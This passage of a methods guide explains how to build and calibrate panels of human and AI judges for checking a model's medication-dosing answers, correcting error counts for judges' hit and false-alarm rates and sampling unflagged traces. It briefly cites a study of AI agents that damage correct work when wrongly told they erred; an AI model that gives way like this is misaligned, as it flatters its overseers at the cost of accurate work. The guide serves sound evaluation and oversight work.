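It also helps to separate what an answer must contain from what merely improves it. In a dosing rubric, for example, checking kidney function would be required and naming the guideline would be helpful. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a language model that Thomson Reuters built for legal and other professional work, describes an AI judge that splits an expert's model answer into required and helpful points and penalises only the omission of required ones. The judge's scores correlated at 0.78 with those of four legal experts, compared with 0.35 for an AI judge that gave a single overall mark. The two judges differed in other ways too,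 so the split may not explain the whole gap.

### Recruiting people who will keep going

Reputation predicts accuracy poorly, so the overseer should invite a wide range of candidates and choose among them by their accuracy on seed traces. For the first pass, the candidates could be ward nurses, newly qualified pharmacists, pharmacology students and an AI judge. For the specialist reviews, Chen and colleagues advise matching people to the exact specialty, because a good cardiologist may not be able to judge cancer treatment. The overseer should look for pharmacologists who regularly dose patients with kidney disease.

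Judges need to be willing to keep rating, as well as skilled at it. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team asked teaching experts to rate the chatbot's conversations against a list of criteria, but the experts found this so tedious that the developers took over, with an AI judge scoring alongside them. The developers reasoned that they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. An overseer can test that belief by giving the developers the same seed questions as everyone else.

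The experts helped write the criteria in 90-minute workshops. Several lost track of whether they were judging the chatbot or improving the criteria for the AI judge. Some wanted to see the criteria beforehand, and one wanted to watch the AI judge's scores change as they edited the criteria. The same expert wrote sample conversations for the project, but could manage only 15 to 20 minutes at a time and felt uneasy about giving "tips and tricks" to a system that might do their job. Experts said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company.

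This was one team at one university, but the remedies take little effort. The overseer can work through an example with each judge before handing out short, varied batches of traces, and can state in writing how the company will use the judges' verdicts.

### Getting judges to apply the rubric in the same way

Chen and colleagues recommend a workflow for raising agreement between experts:

1. Recruit people from the right specialty, and name a neutral expert in advance to break ties.
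2. Check the draft instructions for common faults, such as vague definitions and missing edge cases.
3. Have everyone label the same small batch alone. The batch should be varied and full of hard cases.
4. Discuss the disagreements and revise the instructions.
5. Have the experts label the full set independently, and measure their agreement.
6. Send only the disputed items back for discussion, and use the settled labels as the standard.

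They cite an analysis that found at least one of eight common faults in 77% of evaluation instructions from language-research conferences. However, Thomson Reuters staff wrote the report about their own company's model, and they give no agreement figures from before and after using the workflow. Beesetty's experiment provides better evidence for the second and fourth steps, because clearer instructions alone greatly increased an AI grader's agreement with people.

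Judges who have discussed many cases may also agree because they have got used to one another rather than because the instructions are clear. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisors, checked for this. After two people finished the main labelling, two newcomers labelled 30 of the same conversations using the final instructions. The newcomers' agreement on the two scores was 0.90 and 0.78, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the original pair, so the instructions seem to work for people who didn't help to shape them.

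### Scoring the candidates and choosing how they vote

Suppose specialists write 200 seed traces, half sound and half with a planted error. The overseer uses 100 to choose the judges and keeps the other 100 to measure the chosen panel. The overseer needs the second set because the judges who scored best on the first were probably a little lucky.

*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) scored seven trained judges twice against labels from three experts. The judges labelled a set of model responses, attended a workshop on their disagreements, and labelled again. Comparing the two scores shows which judges start out accurate and which improve with training. An overseer who does the same should use new expert-labelled responses in the second round, because judges may remember the answers they discussed.

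Fifty faulty seeds are too few to rank candidates with similar scores, but enough to identify those who miss most errors. Suppose the three best candidates each catch about 71% of errors and wrongly flag about 20% of sound traces. If they made mistakes independently, a majority vote would catch about 80% of errors and wrongly flag about 10% of sound traces. Equal votes make sense because the three have similar records. Log-odds weights would be worth using if one judge did much better than the others on both sets of seeds.

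Since judges share some mistakes, the overseer should measure the accuracy of the majority verdict directly. On the second set of seeds, the panel catches 40 of the 50 errors and wrongly flags 5 of the 50 sound traces, for a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

### Correcting the count for judges' errors

The panel now grades the 1,000 real traces and flags 180 of them. The error rate isn't 18%, because some flags are false and some errors have no flag. If e is the true error rate, the share of traces flagged should be:

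0.18 = 0.80 × e + 0.10 × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives:

e = (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 11.4%

According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), this correction goes back to a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. It implies these numbers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 91 | 23 | 114 |
| Sound | 89 | 797 | 886 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

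About half of the flags are false, and the panel has missed about 23 errors.

The correction matters most when errors are rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI judge decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. It recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. At those rates, the correction lowers a raw figure of 5% to about 2% but hardly changes a raw figure of 20%.

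The 11.4% is also much less certain than it looks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty from the seeds. In its simplest form, the standard error is:

√[ f(1 − f)/n + e²h(1 − h)/m₁ + (1 − e)²a(1 − a)/m₀ ] / (h − a)

Here f is the share of the n traces that the panel flagged, h is the hit rate measured on m₁ faulty seeds, and a is the false-alarm rate measured on m₀ sound seeds. With 50 seeds of each kind, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points. The 95% margin is therefore about 11 points either way, so the true error rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 23%.

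Most of this uncertainty comes from the sound seeds. If the panel had wrongly flagged six of them instead of five, the estimate would have been 8.8%, and with four it would have been 13.9%. Using 300 sound seeds would cut the margin to about 6 points. Adding faulty seeds would barely change it, but some are still needed to find out who can catch errors.

The correction can give impossible results when there are very few labelled examples. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to an AI judge's counts of invented recommendations. For one film catalogue, part of the correction was based on only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

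### Spending the specialists' time

The overseer can narrow the range by giving the pharmacologists all 180 flagged traces and a random sample of 100 from the other 820. If the pharmacologists make no mistakes, they should find about 91 errors among the flagged traces and about 3 in the random sample.

Each trace in the sample represents 8.2 unflagged traces, so the 3 errors in it imply about 25 missed errors. A count of 3 in 100 gives a wide 95% range, from 5 to 70 missed errors. Adding the 91 errors already found puts the total between about 96 and 161, or 10% to 16% of the traces. This range is far narrower than the one from the seeds alone. If the overseer had given the pharmacologists 280 randomly chosen traces, they would have found only about 32 errors instead of 94.

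Without the random sample, nobody would know how much the panel had missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge flagged no problems in an AI agent's conversations with customers, but human reviewers confirmed 23, and no formula could have recovered the true number from the judge's count of zero.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, also recommend checking some items from every group and weighting each group by its size. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions by the model's stated confidence, then simulated checking 200 of them. The estimated accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when larger groups got more of the checks, and by 4.6 points when every group got the same number. An overseer who only wanted to estimate the dosing errors should therefore review fewer of the flagged traces and more of the rest. Reviewing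 every flagged trace makes sense here because the overseer also wants to fix the errors.

Choi and colleagues also asked whether an AI judge reduces the human work needed to estimate a model's accuracy. People still have to label some answers to measure the judge's error rates, and they could instead check the model's answers directly. On text questions, using the AI judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and model, and on questions with images it never did. An AI judge can still be useful for finding errors to fix.

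The pharmacologists shouldn't know which traces the panel flagged. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed people the AI judge's verdict, which pulls their answers towards it. The overseer can avoid this by mixing the flagged traces with the others.

### Using disagreement to improve the rubric

If the overseer asks specialists about the right cases, their answers can also help the judges who grade later batches. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used disagreement between models to choose these cases in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*. Two education experts had spent six months labelling what tutors do in online mathematics lessons, revising their instructions as they went. The researchers had six models from different companies label 6,595 new remarks by tutors using the first version of those instructions.

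The researchers then tried three ways of using the experts' time. In the most successful, software picked 120 remarks on which the models disagreed. Each expert labelled 60 of them without seeing the models' labels and explained why they chose each label. Another model then rewrote the instructions to match. The researchers tested each version of the instructions by having the six models use it to label 4,032 remarks that the experts had already labelled.

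| Instructions | Models matched the experts' labels | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 53.4% | – |
| Experts edited changes that a model proposed | 52.0% to 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answered a model's questions | 55.2% to 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% | About 300 hours, including labelling |

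Asking experts to check a model's edits achieved almost nothing. The comparison between three hours and 300 is misleading because the experts had already done the six months of work and knew the material well. The same two experts also supplied the test labels. Because He and colleagues didn't try the method with randomly chosen remarks, the experts' reasons may have helped more than the choice of cases. The results also come from a single project.

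In the dosing case, the overseer could ask the pharmacologists to explain their verdicts on traces where the panel disagreed, and add those explanations to the rubric. The overseer still needs the random sample of unflagged traces to find errors that the whole panel misses.

### When the specialists are also wrong

If the pharmacologists are wrong 10% of the time on both faulty and sound traces, their error count for the flagged traces hardly changes, because they miss about 9 of the 91 errors and wrongly fail about 9 of the 89 sound traces. But the random sample of unflagged traces is almost entirely sound, so they would fail about 12 of its 100 traces when only 3 are faulty. Scaled up to all 820 unflagged traces, that suggests 100 errors instead of 23, which raises the estimated overall error rate from 11.4% to 19.1%.

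Choi and colleagues show that the formula used for the panel also works for fallible specialists:

(0.191 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 11.4%

But the overseer has to know the pharmacologists' error rates, so the pharmacologists need seed traces too. The corrected figure is also unreliable with a sample this small. If the pharmacologists marked only 9 of the 100 traces as failures, which would happen about one time in five, the corrected number of missed errors would be negative.

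One remedy is to have a second pharmacologist independently review the 12 or so traces in the sample that the first one failed. If their mistakes are independent, they will both fail only about 3 of these traces, which is close to the number that should fail. The extra reviews bring the total to about 292, which is within the budget. This won't help if both pharmacologists have the same mistaken belief.

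If the pharmacologists made no mistakes, fixing what they found would leave about 20 of the original 114 errors. If they were wrong 10% of the time, about 30 would remain. Marking sound traces as failed can also do harm if the overseer sends them back to the model for correction. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) is about AI agents that damage correct work when someone wrongly tells them they made a mistake.

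### Recording splits and auditing with fresh seeds

If the pharmacologists still disagree after a second opinion, the overseer should keep each one's original verdict and note whether they differ because of missing information, uncertain evidence or values. Chen and colleagues' workflow ends with a single settled label, which is fine when the disagreement comes from a slip but hides a real dispute. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* describes a protocol that keeps both the original labels and a record of how the experts settled their differences. The definitions are fixed before the sample is chosen, and two experts then label it independently, quoting the evidence for each label.

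The panel's hit rate and false-alarm rate apply only to traces like the seeds. If a new version of the model makes subtler errors, the panel might catch only 60% of them instead of 80%. If it still flags 18% of traces, an overseer using the old rates would estimate, as before, that it misses about 23 errors per 1,000 traces. The true error rate would be 16%, and the panel would be missing about 64 errors per 1,000.

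Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using one shared set of error rates to correct an AI judge's verdicts on two models can reverse their ranking. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, but the corrected results put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones when grading Gemma. It accepted Gemma's correct answers only 9 points more often than its wrong ones, compared with 38 points for Qwen.

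The overseer should therefore make new seeds from each new model's own traces, with new kinds of error, and mix a few into the panel's ordinary work. If the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate becomes small, the correction will magnify any mistake in measuring those rates. The overseer then needs better judges or more direct review by specialists.

### Matching judges to tasks

The dosing panel suits one kind of work. Other tasks call for different judges and different ways of combining them:

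| Task | Judges | How to combine their verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Checking copied numbers, arithmetic and citations | A crowd, filtered by seed questions | Majority vote, with splits and a random sample going to a careful checker |
| Applying precise written criteria | Trained lay judges or an AI judge | Majority vote, corrected for measured errors, with a specialist checking a sample |
| Finding a wrong method or a missing step | Specialists who did well on similar seed traces | Equal votes, or log-odds weights if one judge has a clear and lasting lead |
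| Estimating a quantity nobody can measure yet | Specialists who give ranges and answer seed questions | Average the probability distributions, with performance weights if there are enough good seeds |
| Predicting whether a treatment will work | Specialists who give probabilities | Private estimates, discussion, then an average of second private estimates, scored once the outcome is known |
| Checking a formal proof | A proof checker, with specialists reading the formal statement | Accept the proof only if both checks succeed |
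| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | The people affected and those responsible for the decision | Keep the spread of views, and state whose priorities settled the choice |

### What to report about a panel

Fiedler advises making a weaker claim when the judges' measured error rates look poor, instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result. Readers can tell whether an overseer has done this only if the overseer publishes enough about the panel:

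- who the judges are, how the overseer found and trained them, and whether they have a stake in the result
- the rubric, with the questions of value marked
- how many sound and faulty seeds there were, who wrote them, and which kinds of error they contained
- whether the overseer measured the panel on different seeds from those used to choose it
- the panel's hit rate and false-alarm rate, with raw counts for each kind of error
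- how the overseer combined the verdicts, and whether that choice came before the results
- the raw share of flagged items, the corrected error rate, and a margin that includes uncertainty from the seeds
- how many unflagged items specialists reviewed, what they found, and how often the specialists themselves are wrong
- the verdicts before discussion, and the disagreements that remained afterwards
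- which model wrote the items, and when the overseer last tested the judges on that model's work
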